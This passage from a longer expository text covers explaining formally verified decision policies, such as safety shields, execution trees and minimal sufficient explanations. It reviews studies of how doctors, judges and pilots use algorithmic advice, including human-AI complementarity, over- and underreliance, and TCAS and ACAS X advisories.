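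In Rieder and colleagues' example, a car is at position 3, an object is at position 7, and the car's operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres, and shows that keeping the speed would be acceptable if the distance were greater. The execution tree shows that if the car kept its speed, it would move to position 5 and then hit the object within two more steps, even if it braked from there.

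When the outcomes are uncertain, the software collects the most probable sequences that end in failure until their total probability exceeds the threshold. In one test, an agent crossed a frozen lake with holes and slipped on 5% of its moves. The threshold was 0.075, and the sequences after one blocked step north had a total probability of 0.08. For treatment C, a single sequence is enough. The patient remains ill with probability 0.3 and then dies with probability 0.8, so the sequence has probability 0.24.

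An execution tree of this kind contains only the failures. A doctor who sees C followed by death might not realise that 76% of patients survive even in the worst case, so the screen should show this figure too. The tree also assumes that everyone acts as safely as possible after the blocked action. If they don't, the real risk is higher.

Rieder and colleagues compared the size of the shield's original table with the sizes of a single tree for the whole shield and the first two levels of their own method. The highway shields kept a self-driving car at a safe distance from other vehicles, and the taxiing shields kept an aircraft near the centreline.

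| Task | Table | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level trees, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing, first model | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, second model | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

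Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree of any kind. The extra levels help considerably in the two variable-speed cases but hardly at all in some of the others. In the two-lane case with variable speed, the second-level trees average 33 nodes, but one had 81 and the others were small. For the three-lane version, an appendix gives somewhat different sizes, with just under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second.

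Node counts also exaggerate the benefit for a user with a single query, who reads only one path through the tree. If the trees were evenly balanced, the single tree with 555 nodes would take eight or nine questions to reach an answer. The first-level tree would take about five and the second-level tree another four or five, so the total would be no lower. The advantage of the levels is that the user gets a meaningful answer ("critical") halfway and can decide whether to continue.

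The trees were small partly because the researchers supplied suitable questions, such as how much distance will remain if the car accelerates. They note that one more question about special cases would have made the tree for the largest highway task drastically smaller, but would have required more detailed knowledge of driving. On the frozen lake, the trees grew when holes covered a fifth of the area, because holes close together make critical and dangerous states harder to tell apart. In medicine, patients with several interacting problems could similarly get the longest explanations.

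The classification trees match the shield exactly in the model, but the model can be wrong. While training an agent on the largest highway task, Rieder and colleagues saw a few crashes despite the shield, because the model did not describe the simulator perfectly. For those crashes, the trees would have faithfully explained why the shield allowed a fatal action. Only the researchers used the explanations, and they name a user study as future work.

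### Which facts settled the advice

A doctor may also ask which facts about a patient determined the recommendation. In an invented example, a policy recommends a vasopressor when mean arterial pressure is below 65 and the patient either has lactate above 2 or has already received fluids. A patient has a pressure of 58 and a lactate of 3, and has received fluids. The pressure and the fluids are together enough to determine the recommendation, because any patient with the same pressure who has received fluids would get the same one, whatever their lactate.

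A verified explanation is a set of facts for which somebody has proved this. For a policy π, a patient x and a set of facts F, the condition is

π(y) = π(x) for every possible patient y who has the same facts F as x

The set is minimal if removing any fact from it breaks the condition. Software can find a minimal set by starting with all the facts and testing them one at a time. For each fact, a verifier checks whether the recommendation could change if that fact and those already dropped were free to vary. The software drops the fact if the recommendation couldn't change, and keeps it otherwise.

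For this patient, the software might test lactate first. The fluids still satisfy the second half of the rule, so it drops lactate and then has to keep the fluids and the pressure. If it tested the fluids first, it would drop them and keep lactate. Both explanations are true and minimal, but a doctor who saw only the first could wrongly conclude that the policy ignores lactate. The screen could show both sets, or let the doctor choose which facts to test first.

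With the 47 readings in ICU-Sepsis, this procedure needs 47 checks. Finding the smallest possible set can be much harder, because 47 readings have about 140 trillion subsets. For a large neural network, even one check may run out of time. The software then has to keep that reading in the explanation, which remains correct but may be longer than necessary.

A user can also ask what would have to be different for the advice to change. Here, raising the pressure from 58 to 65 is enough on its own. Lowering lactate would change the advice only if the patient had also not had fluids. Any change that alters the advice must affect at least one fact in every sufficient set, because a set left unchanged would still fix the recommendation.

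Verification can also prove that no smaller change would alter the advice. If a network is provably locally robust within a certain distance of the patient's readings, any change that alters the advice must be larger than that distance. If the advice provably stays the same until the pressure rises by 7, the doctor can also compare that margin with the error of the blood-pressure monitor.

A decision tree provides a sufficient set without extra work, because the answers on the path to a leaf fix the action. But the path may include unnecessary questions. Suppose a tree for the vasopressor rule asks about lactate first. For a patient with low lactate, low pressure and previous fluids, the path contains three questions, although the answers about pressure and fluids are enough to fix the action. Applying the procedure above to this path would remove the question about lactate.

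All of these proofs depend on which patients the verifier counts as possible. If it allows combinations of readings that never occur in the human body, the explanation may include facts that make no difference for real patients. If it allows only the 717 states of ICU-Sepsis, the explanation may omit facts that matter. Each state is an average over many records, so probably few states have exactly the same average blood pressure. A blood pressure that occurs in only one state identifies that state and therefore fixes the recommended dose. The verifier could then prove that blood pressure alone determines the dose, but this would not show how the policy responds to blood pressure. Allowing each reading to vary within a realistic range would avoid this problem, but the proof would then have to cover patients outside the model's list of states.

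Gross's shuffling test showed that the sepsis policy relied on earlier fluid doses. A doctor who saw only separate explanations for individual patients might never have noticed this. But such a test doesn't guarantee that a given set of facts was enough to determine the policy's choice for a particular patient.

Counterfactual changes show what would alter the advice, not the illness, so a doctor should not conclude that raising the pressure to 65 would cure the patient. Some changes are also impossible, such as taking back fluids the patient received this morning. For C, the most informative change may be one in the model, the minimum for later survival at which C would join the verified set, because a doctor or a committee could look for evidence on that point.

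### What people remember

A doctor cannot carry a tree with 57 nodes in memory. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, investigated whether a single rule drawn from a learned policy could improve people's decisions. Each rule, or tip, has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". In all other situations people continue to do what they would have done anyway:

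π_with tip(s) = the tip's action if its condition holds in s, and π_human(s) otherwise

The best tip is the one that gives this combined policy the highest expected result. It may differ considerably from the most important rule of the best policy. Treatment E from the section on authority gives a survival probability of 0.95 if a second drug follows and 0.50 if it doesn't, while treatment A gives 0.85. Suppose doctors give E to half their patients and A to the other half, and never give the second drug.

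| Tip | Survival if doctors follow it |
|---|---|
| None | 0.675 |
| On arrival, give E | 0.50 |
| On arrival, give A | 0.85 |
| After E, give the second drug | 0.90 |

The tip "Give E" copies the first step of the best policy exactly, but it is the worst of these tips. The tip about the second drug is the best because it corrects the doctors' most harmful mistake. It wouldn't help doctors who always give A, because it would never apply to them. Choosing a good tip therefore requires knowing what people already do, which Bastani and colleagues estimate from records of past decisions. They can't measure directly from these records how well a tip would work, because following it leads people into situations they rarely encountered before, so they use an approximation to avoid testing every possible tip in an experiment.

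They tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a game in which participants run a virtual kitchen. Players assign the steps of each order to three workers with different skills and try to finish all the orders quickly. Leaving a worker idle until a suitable task comes up is sometimes better than assigning a task the worker does slowly. Some participants played three identical rounds. Others played two such rounds and then four more without their chef, which meant unlearning their earlier strategy. The tips came from comparing people's play with that of an unverified neural network.

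Participants who received the algorithm's tip did significantly better than those who received no tip or a tip from simpler methods. They didn't follow it blindly, and as they gained experience they found further improvements that it did not mention. These results are direct evidence that the tip was useful, because the experiment measured how well people did the task and not just whether they understood or liked the explanation. However, the tip was extremely brief and gave a very incomplete description of the network's whole policy.

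It is less clear how well this would carry over to a verified policy. The kitchen stayed almost the same from round to round, whereas patients differ. A tip also has no certificate of its own because, as with other advice, the result depends on what people do the rest of the time. The players' initiative helped in the kitchen, but similar initiative could lead doctors to apply a tip to patients not covered by any proof. The condition in the tip is therefore as important as the action, and doctors need to remember both.

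Examples are another way to teach a policy. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how two simulated robots behave. One was a taxi that delivered a package on a small grid. It lost one point for every action and extra points for mud, and earned a reward at recharge stations. The other could pick up a skateboard to lose fewer points on its remaining moves. The study replaced things like mud with neutral symbols so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. It did not involve formal verification.

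Each demonstration limits what the robot's priorities can be. If the taxi makes a detour of two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the mud must cost at least two points. If it drives through the mud when the detour would take four extra steps, the mud costs at most four. A learner who has seen both knows that the cost is between two and four and can predict many other routes. Mathematically, if w contains the weights of the robot's priorities and μ counts how often each feature occurs on a route, every demonstration gives a constraint

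w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

Earlier lessons of this kind showed only correct behaviour, and learners still had trouble with complicated policies. Narayan borrowed a technique from mathematics teaching, where pupils who correct wrong solutions tend to remember the material better. Participants saw the robot take a wrong route, had to correct it, and explained their reasoning. Narayan compared three forms of practice test within the same series of lessons.

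The findings suggest that seeing wrong routes and explaining their reasoning helped people remember the policy. Participants who worked out the robot's priorities from its routes, as in the mud example, were best at predicting what it would do. But someone who can predict a policy's advice perfectly may still not know when to reject it, and an explanation may even make people trust bad advice.

Hospitals could produce such exercises easily, because model checkers already generate wrong examples. For the kidney rule, trainees could look for the mistake in a course of treatment before the software shows them the counterexample and its explanation. For C, they could see a patient's symptoms and an order for C, predict what the shield will do, and then compare their reasons with the execution tree. Since Narayan's result concerns retention, hospitals should test the trainees again some weeks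 later, including on patients for whom the policy has no proof.

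## Testing whether people decide better

Doctors may know a policy's rules and understand its explanations but treat patients no better than they would without it. To test whether the policy improves their decisions, a hospital needs three results for comparable patients: how well doctors decide on their own, how well they decide with the policy's advice, and how well the policy does when doctors always follow it. Without the last result, a study can show that the advice helps doctors, but not whether patients would have done better if doctors had always followed it.

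### A pair that beats the doctor but not the policy

Suppose 100 patients can each receive treatment A or B, and a panel of experts later works out which was better for each patient. The policy recommends A every time, which is right for 70 patients. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Right choices among the 70 who need A | Right choices among the 30 who need B | Total right | Patients who get A |
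|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 42 | 18 | 60 | 54 |
| Policy alone | 70 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Doctors with advice | 57 | 9 | 66 | 78 |
| Doctors with advice and a persuasive explanation | 62 | 4 | 66 | 88 |
| Doctors with advice who must give a reason for choosing B | 67 | 6 | 73 | 91 |

The advice raises the doctors' score from 60 to 66, but the policy alone scores 70. The doctors correct nine of its mistakes and reject its advice 13 times when it is right. Researchers use "augmentation" for a gain like this one, where the pair beats the person alone, and "synergy" or "complementarity" only when the pair beats both the person and the software.

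Let p be the share of patients for whom the advice is right, r the share of these for whom doctors reject it, and c the share of the remaining patients for whom doctors find the better treatment. Then

pair − policy = (1 − p) · c − p · r

Here the difference is 0.09 − 0.13 = −0.04. The better the policy, the harder it is for doctors to improve on it. If the advice were right for 95 patients in 100 and doctors rejected 6% of the good advice, they would decide wrongly for 5.7 of those 95 patients and could correct the advice for at most the other five.

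A hospital with these results could try to get doctors to reject good advice less often. In the last row of the table, doctors can choose B only if they enter a fact that the model lacks. They then make three needless departures instead of 13 and still catch six mistakes, so doctors using the policy do better than the policy alone. Real doctors may not respond this way, so this would need testing. If doctors using the policy still do worse than the policy alone under every design, the hospital can give them the final word anyway, because the law requires oversight or because patients' wishes matter, but it should know that this means four fewer right choices in every hundred.

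A test should weight each mistake by its consequences. If choosing the poorer treatment lowers a patient's chance of survival by 0.03, four wrong choices per hundred patients would lead to about 0.12 additional deaths on average. Wrongly choosing C four times could lead to considerably more.

### Choosing the patients and the measures

A test that uses patients simulated from the policy's own model cannot measure what doctors add to the policy. If the policy is optimal in that model, as Gross's sepsis policy was, and doctors see only the information in the model, they cannot do better than the policy on average. The test therefore needs to include patients about whom the doctor knows something the model leaves out, and patients for whom the model's assumptions are wrong.

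Researchers usually include more wrong advice than doctors would meet on a ward, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to see how doctors handle it. The total score then depends on an arbitrary mix of right and wrong advice, which is a reason to report r and c separately. A hospital can put its own estimate of p into the formula, though doctors may become more or less suspicious as the share of wrong advice changes.

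The usual measure of overreliance is how often people follow wrong advice. In the third row of the table, doctors do so for 21 of 30 patients, or 70%. But doctors without advice gave A to 12 of these patients, so the advice accounts for only nine of the 21. Underreliance, the rejection of right advice, occurs in 13 of 70 cases, or 19%. To see the effect on individual decisions, researchers can ask for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. Asking first may itself change behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

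People can agree with advice more often without making better decisions. In the fourth row, the explanation leads doctors to accept ten more recommendations, five right and five wrong, so the number of correct decisions stays at 66. A study that counted only agreement would report an improvement.

Survival matters most, but comparing displays by survival requires very large trials. A trial needs about 3,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 0.88 and 0.90. In a simulated case, researchers can instead score the decision itself, using expert ratings or the survival probability they built into the case. They also need to record how long each decision takes and how demanding doctors find the work, because a display that works well on a quiet afternoon may be useless on a busy night. Trust and satisfaction are worth recording too, but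 they can't replace these measures because doctors can be satisfied with bad advice.

### Averages over many experiments

Results like the third row of the table are common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that reported all three results. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

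How well people and software did together depended strongly on which was better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (0.46), but when the software was better, the pair did worse than the software alone (−0.54).

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from how people used it. By the formula above, people must have correctly identified at least 63% of the birds that the AI got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This hypothesis would explain why doctors find it hard to improve a policy that outperforms them.

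Choosing a treatment is also the less favourable type of task. The effect of pairing people with software was negative when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), and positive but not significantly different from zero when they created text or images (0.19). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the software's output. Only three experiments divided the work into parts beforehand, too few to show whether that works better.

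Most of the software in that review was not generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI and reported much the same pattern in 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier review. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's own performance, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The close match with the earlier, manual review makes a gross error less likely.

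*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an experiment showing how a person and an algorithm together can decide better than either alone. The experiment asked 1,083 people to decide which of 25 imaginary applicants to hire. Participants knew the job each person had applied for, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Perfect use of either fact alone would make 76% of decisions correct. Participants knew that all applicants for engineering jobs were good. Applicants for sales and communications jobs included both good and bad ones.

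| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best guess for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |

With the ordinary advice, people did as well as the algorithm alone, at 76%. The second kind of advice ignored engineers, on the assumption that participants would hire them regardless. Most applicants of one personality type were good, but the good ones were mainly engineers, so it advised against hiring that type. Participants overruled it often enough to do better than they could have with either source alone.

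This is closer to the situation of a doctor with bedside information than the wildfire game was, because players in that game knew nothing that the network lacked. But the participants had an easier task than a doctor, since they could look up a chart of all 25 applicants and read how the algorithm worked. Advice of this kind is also less accurate for anyone who follows it blindly. A hospital could limit that danger by drawing the advice only from a verified action set, so that a doctor who never overrules it still gives every patient a treatment that meets the specification.

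### Better decisions or more agreement

The two reviews differ on explanations. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference to the gain over people alone or to the comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone. In the 2026 review, systems with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

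Even if the explanations caused the gain, they may have done so by making people agree with the software more often. When the software is better than the person, following it more often raises the person's score, even if the explanation doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. Only a comparison with the software alone can separate the effect of agreeing more often from that of judging advice better, and the 2026 review reports no corresponding benefit in that comparison.

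A simple explanation did not even increase intensive-care doctors' agreement with an AI's advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 of these doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for 16 sepsis patients each. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a policy learned from about 17,000 patient records, with no formally proven properties. Each doctor saw some patients in each of four conditions.

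| Information shown | Average change in fluid dose | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83 seconds |
| Doses that other doctors gave | 70 ml per hour | 83 seconds |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml per hour | 79 seconds |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml per hour | 83 seconds |

The changes are relative to doctors who saw no extra information, and they were significant only for the two AI conditions. The explanation showed which of the patient's readings mattered most to the recommendation. It did not make the advice more influential, and the differences in time were not significant. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did, so their ratings were a poor guide to the explanations' effect.

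Nagendran and colleagues did not measure whether the new doses were better, because no accepted right answer exists for most of these patients. The study therefore shows that AI advice changes the doses doctors choose, but not whether it improves or worsens care. The researchers also suggest that the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone, and some participants found the highlighted readings physiologically implausible.

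By contrast, the tradeoff explanations for robot routes improved people's judgements, probably because participants could check each alternative against a price list. A list of important readings gives a doctor nothing to check the dose against. The verified explanations in the previous section have the same limitation, since they prove that certain facts determined the advice but not that the advice suits the patient.

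### Wrong and unsafe advice in intensive care

How doctors respond to bad advice matters more for safety than their average score. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The evidence for sepsis is more encouraging. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues described earlier, physicians who saw a single, often poor recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it.

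They also scored higher than unaided physicians, but the difference was not significant, so the study does not establish complementarity. The result fits the pattern in the 2024 review, where pairs did well if the person was better than the software. Sivaraman and colleagues think weak advice helped because it prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, advice can be useful even when it is wrong, and counting accepted recommendations would not measure this benefit.

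Those physicians worked through written cases, whereas *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) used a simulated ward. Doctors prescribed for six patients before and after seeing the AI's suggestions, some of which were deliberately unsafe. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). This figure again measures the AI's influence, since a change could make a prescription better or worse.

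Some doctors let unsafe recommendations through. Those who missed the most tended to start with doses further from the group's average, but the correlation was not significant, so a hospital could not rely on unusual prescribing to identify the doctors who need more protection. Initial doses also varied widely among doctors with identical information, so it is hard to call a dose wrong merely because few colleagues would give it.

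The researchers therefore have to check their labels before the test. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes a similar set-up, with a mannequin, patient data and an experimenter playing the nurse. Three doctors on the team designed the cases, and colleagues who tried them out beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Without this check, a doctor who sensibly disagreed with the designers would be counted as misled by bad advice.

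### Judges and risk scores

When people make real decisions, researchers see only the outcome of the option chosen. For example, a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released on a promise alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this situation and applied it to interim data from their randomized trial.

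The software in the trial used a fixed formula to score the risks that a defendant would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, based on age and criminal history. A second formula turned the scores into a recommendation. Neither formula had a certificate. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases.

Call bail unnecessary if the person would have behaved well without it. Because chance decided which cases came with scores, the share of people who would behave well after a plain release is the same in both groups, apart from random variation. Each of them is either released, which the researchers can observe, or receives unnecessary bail, which they cannot. If one number goes up, the other must go down by the same amount:

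change in unnecessary bail = −(change in releases that turn out well)

Suppose 60% of all cases end in a release that turns out well when the judge has no scores, and 63% when the judge has them. Unnecessary bail has then fallen by three percentage points, although nobody can identify which defendants received it. The researchers can count mistaken releases directly. They add the change in unnecessary bail to the change in mistaken releases, with a weight for how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

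The calculation assumes that the scores affect what happens only through the judge's choice. This could fail in a hospital, because a doctor who sees a warning beside B may still give B but watch the patient more closely. The method also defines a right decision only by what would happen after the milder option. It suits a choice between treating and waiting better than a choice between A and B, where the outcomes of both matter.

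The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with scores and 69.9% without them, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly. The persuasive explanation in the invented table also increased agreement without improving decisions, though the judge here received scores rather than an argument.

No group in the trial had the formula decide alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on how well it would have done. Where the formula and the judge agreed, their results are the same. Where the formula recommended bail and the judge released the person, the outcome is on record. The remaining cases, in which the formula recommended release but the judge demanded bail, have unknown outcomes and made up 7% to 9% of the total. The researchers calculated the best and worst possibilities for these cases and found that the formula would have required unnecessary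 bail considerably more often than the judge.

They also looked for cases in which a judge should simply follow the recommendation. Their rule replaces the judge's decision with the recommendation only if this reduces errors even under the worst assumption about the unknown outcomes, much as a worst-case policy does. For new crimes, the rule follows the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and for new crime are relatively high and the software has also flagged a risk of violence. The gain was tiny, about four fewer errors per thousand cases. Showing the scores only in such extreme cases would prevent about ten errors per thousand.

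### Choosing the help for each case

A judge can use a rule to decide when to follow the software, but the software could also adjust how much help it gives in each case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) treated this choice of how much help to give as an MDP in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited an imaginary person, such as someone with osteoporosis, and an expert had determined the right answers. For each question, the software could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation without a recommendation, or a recommendation on request.

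Each of the 64 states combined the question's topic, whether the AI's recommendation was right, how well the participant had done at the start and so far on that topic, and whether the participant generally liked to think hard. The software used the answers of 142 people who received varied kinds of help to learn which kind led to the most correct answers in each state. It mostly gave the AI's recommendation when the recommendation was right and withheld it when it was wrong.

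In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people who received help chosen in this way did better than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. One group in each experiment also did better than the AI alone. In the first, people who liked to think hard got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people who did not like to think hard got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI. Because the group differed between the experiments, this result looks less stable than the advantage over fixed help.

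A more serious problem is that the software could detect when its own recommendation was wrong, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. There were only two options, so it could have recommended the other one and been right every time. The comparison with an AI that scores 71% is therefore too favourable to the pair. The experiments do show that holding back bad advice helps, if something can detect it.

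Explanations without a recommendation had mixed effects. In the second experiment, participants who did not like to think hard learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also accepted more wrong advice. People can think about a plausible argument and still be misled by it. In the first experiment, greater trust tended to go with more overreliance, so a display that raised trust would not necessarily be safer. When help was available on request, participants who did not like to think hard opened it 21% of the time and the others 52%, so people could easily skip a certificate that they had to click a button to see.

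### What carries over to verified policies

None of the software in these studies had a certificate, but the three-way comparison and the measures of reliance also apply to verified policies. A proof makes one part of the comparison easier, because a model checker can compute how well the policy would perform alone in the model. People probably tend to reject good advice from verified policies too. A certificate might reduce this tendency, but no experiment described here tested that.

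The error rates do not carry over to verified policies. The recommendations were wrong in a little over a quarter of the exercise questions, by design, and in about two thirds of the difficult sepsis decisions. A verified policy can also give bad advice, but mainly for reasons that someone can list beforehand: a false reading, an assumption that fails, or a goal that the specification omits. Doctors would have to recognise these situations, which is a different skill from noticing that a dose looks odd.

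Software can check some of them itself. It can detect that a patient's readings lie outside the model and withhold the recommendation, but unlike the software in the exercise study, it cannot determine for certain that its advice is wrong.

A proof could also make decisions worse. If the word "proved" persuades doctors to accept advice for patients the proof does not cover, c will fall where it matters most. The password-manager study gives some reason to worry about this.

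### The missing experiment

A test of these possibilities would give all doctors the same verified policy and independently vary whether the screen shows the certificate, the explanation and the optimality information, which makes eight displays. A study that compared only a bare recommendation with a screen containing all three could find an improvement without showing which part caused it, or whether one part did harm that another offset.

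The model should be somewhat larger than the six-state example, so that the recommendation varies and doctors cannot learn to expect A. Each doctor could treat 24 simulated patients, which would take about half an hour at the pace of the doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues. The advice would be right for 18 of the patients. The other six would need a treatment other than the one advised, for three different reasons.

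| Patients | Why the advice is wrong | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The patient dreads a side effect that the specification ignores. | Optimality information, which shows how little survival the other treatment would cost |
| 2 | A faulty monitor has supplied a false reading. | The explanation, which names the readings that settled the advice |
| 2 | The patient has a type of infection that was absent from the records. | The certificate, which states the patients and assumptions it covers |

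An element that works as intended should help mainly in its own row. If it makes doctors accept the advice more often in all three rows, it is merely persuasive, even if it raises the total score because most of the advice is right. Another group could see only the word "verified" instead of the full certificate, to test whether doctors respond to the certificate's content or to the label.

Half of the doctors see each element and half do not, so with 30 doctors per display, or 240 in all, every comparison uses all of them, 120 against 120. If about 60% of decisions are right and decisions by the same doctor are weakly correlated (0.1), the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points over all patients. For the same chance of detection, the difference must be about 9 points for the six patients with wrong advice and about 13 for a single row of the table.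 Testing whether two elements work better together would take roughly four times as many doctors for an effect of the same size. Another 60 doctors without any advice would provide the first of the three results. The design fixes the policy's own score at 18 out of 24.

Other doctors should try the cases beforehand, to check that they are difficult as well as to check the labels. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports that many clinicians found sepsis cases straightforward even though the researchers had selected them for their complexity, and that they disliked AI interventions in routine decisions. Many reconsidered their first choice when they saw what their peers had done, and differences in risk between treatment plans then helped them weigh the options. This supports showing the optimality information as a difference between treatments. Peers' choices may also be worth testing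 as a fourth element, though this would double the number of displays.

Before the experiment begins, researchers should fix the main outcomes as r, c and the survival probability lost through wrong choices. Time, workload and whether doctors opened each element would help explain the results. A display that did well could then go into a hospital trial that randomly assigns which patients' doctors see it. Doctors would keep the final decision, and researchers could compare survival directly between the groups.

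## Watching how the advice is used in service

Even a successful trial cannot show how doctors will use a policy years later, when it has become routine. Aviation has a long record of how pilots use automated advice in routine service. Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried a computer that instructs pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Ground radar stations record both the instructions and the aircraft's movements.

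### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that reply to its signals. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the aircraft will soon come too close. If so, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". It calculates the vertical distance between the aircraft at their closest point if the pilot climbs and if the pilot descends, and chooses the direction that gives the larger distance. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that leaves enough vertical distance, 400 feet in the paper's example.

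The calculations assume that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. For example, an aircraft in level flight might get a "climb" advisory 20 seconds before it would meet another aircraft at the same height. The advisory requires a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

| Pilot's response | Height gained in 20 seconds |
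|---|---|
| As TCAS assumes | 336 feet |
| Correct, but starts after 10 seconds | 211 feet |
| Starts on time, but climbs at only 400 feet per minute | 97 feet |
| None | 0 feet |

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The third pilot could still have a near mid-air collision, even after responding promptly and in the right direction. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond.

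Engineers wrote TCAS as a large collection of if-then rules rather than computing it from an MDP, and it was never a verified policy in the sense used so far. The effects of changing one rule can be hard to predict, and TCAS issued more unnecessary advisories as traffic grew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore supported the development of a successor, ACAS X.

ACAS X comes from an MDP. For vertical advisories, the state consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they are too close horizontally. The actions are the advisories. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random, and it assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A program computes the value of every advisory in every state, working backwards from the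 moment of possible collision. An aircraft equipped with ACAS X carries the resulting table. Because its sensors are imprecise, the software averages the table's values over the states the aircraft might be in, then picks the advisory with the best average.

The MDP also models the pilot's response delay with a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each second. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be 5 seconds, but about a third of pilots would still not have responded by then (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An advisory that works only if the pilot reacts on time therefore gets a lower value than it would under TCAS's fixed delay.

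### What has been proved about ACAS X

Optimizing a table does not prove that it prevents collisions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, considered it infeasible to verify the software directly because the table would produce at least half a trillion cases. They instead proved which regions are safe, where a safe region is a set of positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows a given advisory will not have a near mid-air collision. An advisory is safe if every permitted way of following it keeps the aircraft in the region. One can then compare the table's advisories with these regions.

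Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may also manoeuvre, even unhelpfully. They used a theorem prover to prove that, under stated conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids the collision. One condition is that the pilot's aircraft can accelerate hard enough to compensate for any acceleration by the other aircraft.

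The proofs also assume that the pilot complies. Under the ACAS X specification, the pilot has 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory and is then expected to accelerate at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches the advised speed. The theorem does not cover a pilot who ignores the advisory or stops accelerating at 400 feet per minute, short of the advised speed. Only observation can show how often pilots meet this condition.

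### Nine million flight hours

The large studies of compliance concern TCAS, so they do not show how pilots treat advice with a certificate. However, the airliner version of ACAS X uses the same displays as TCAS and nearly the same announcements. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), by IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL (the European organisation for the safety of air navigation), recommends assessing pilots' responses to both systems in the same way.

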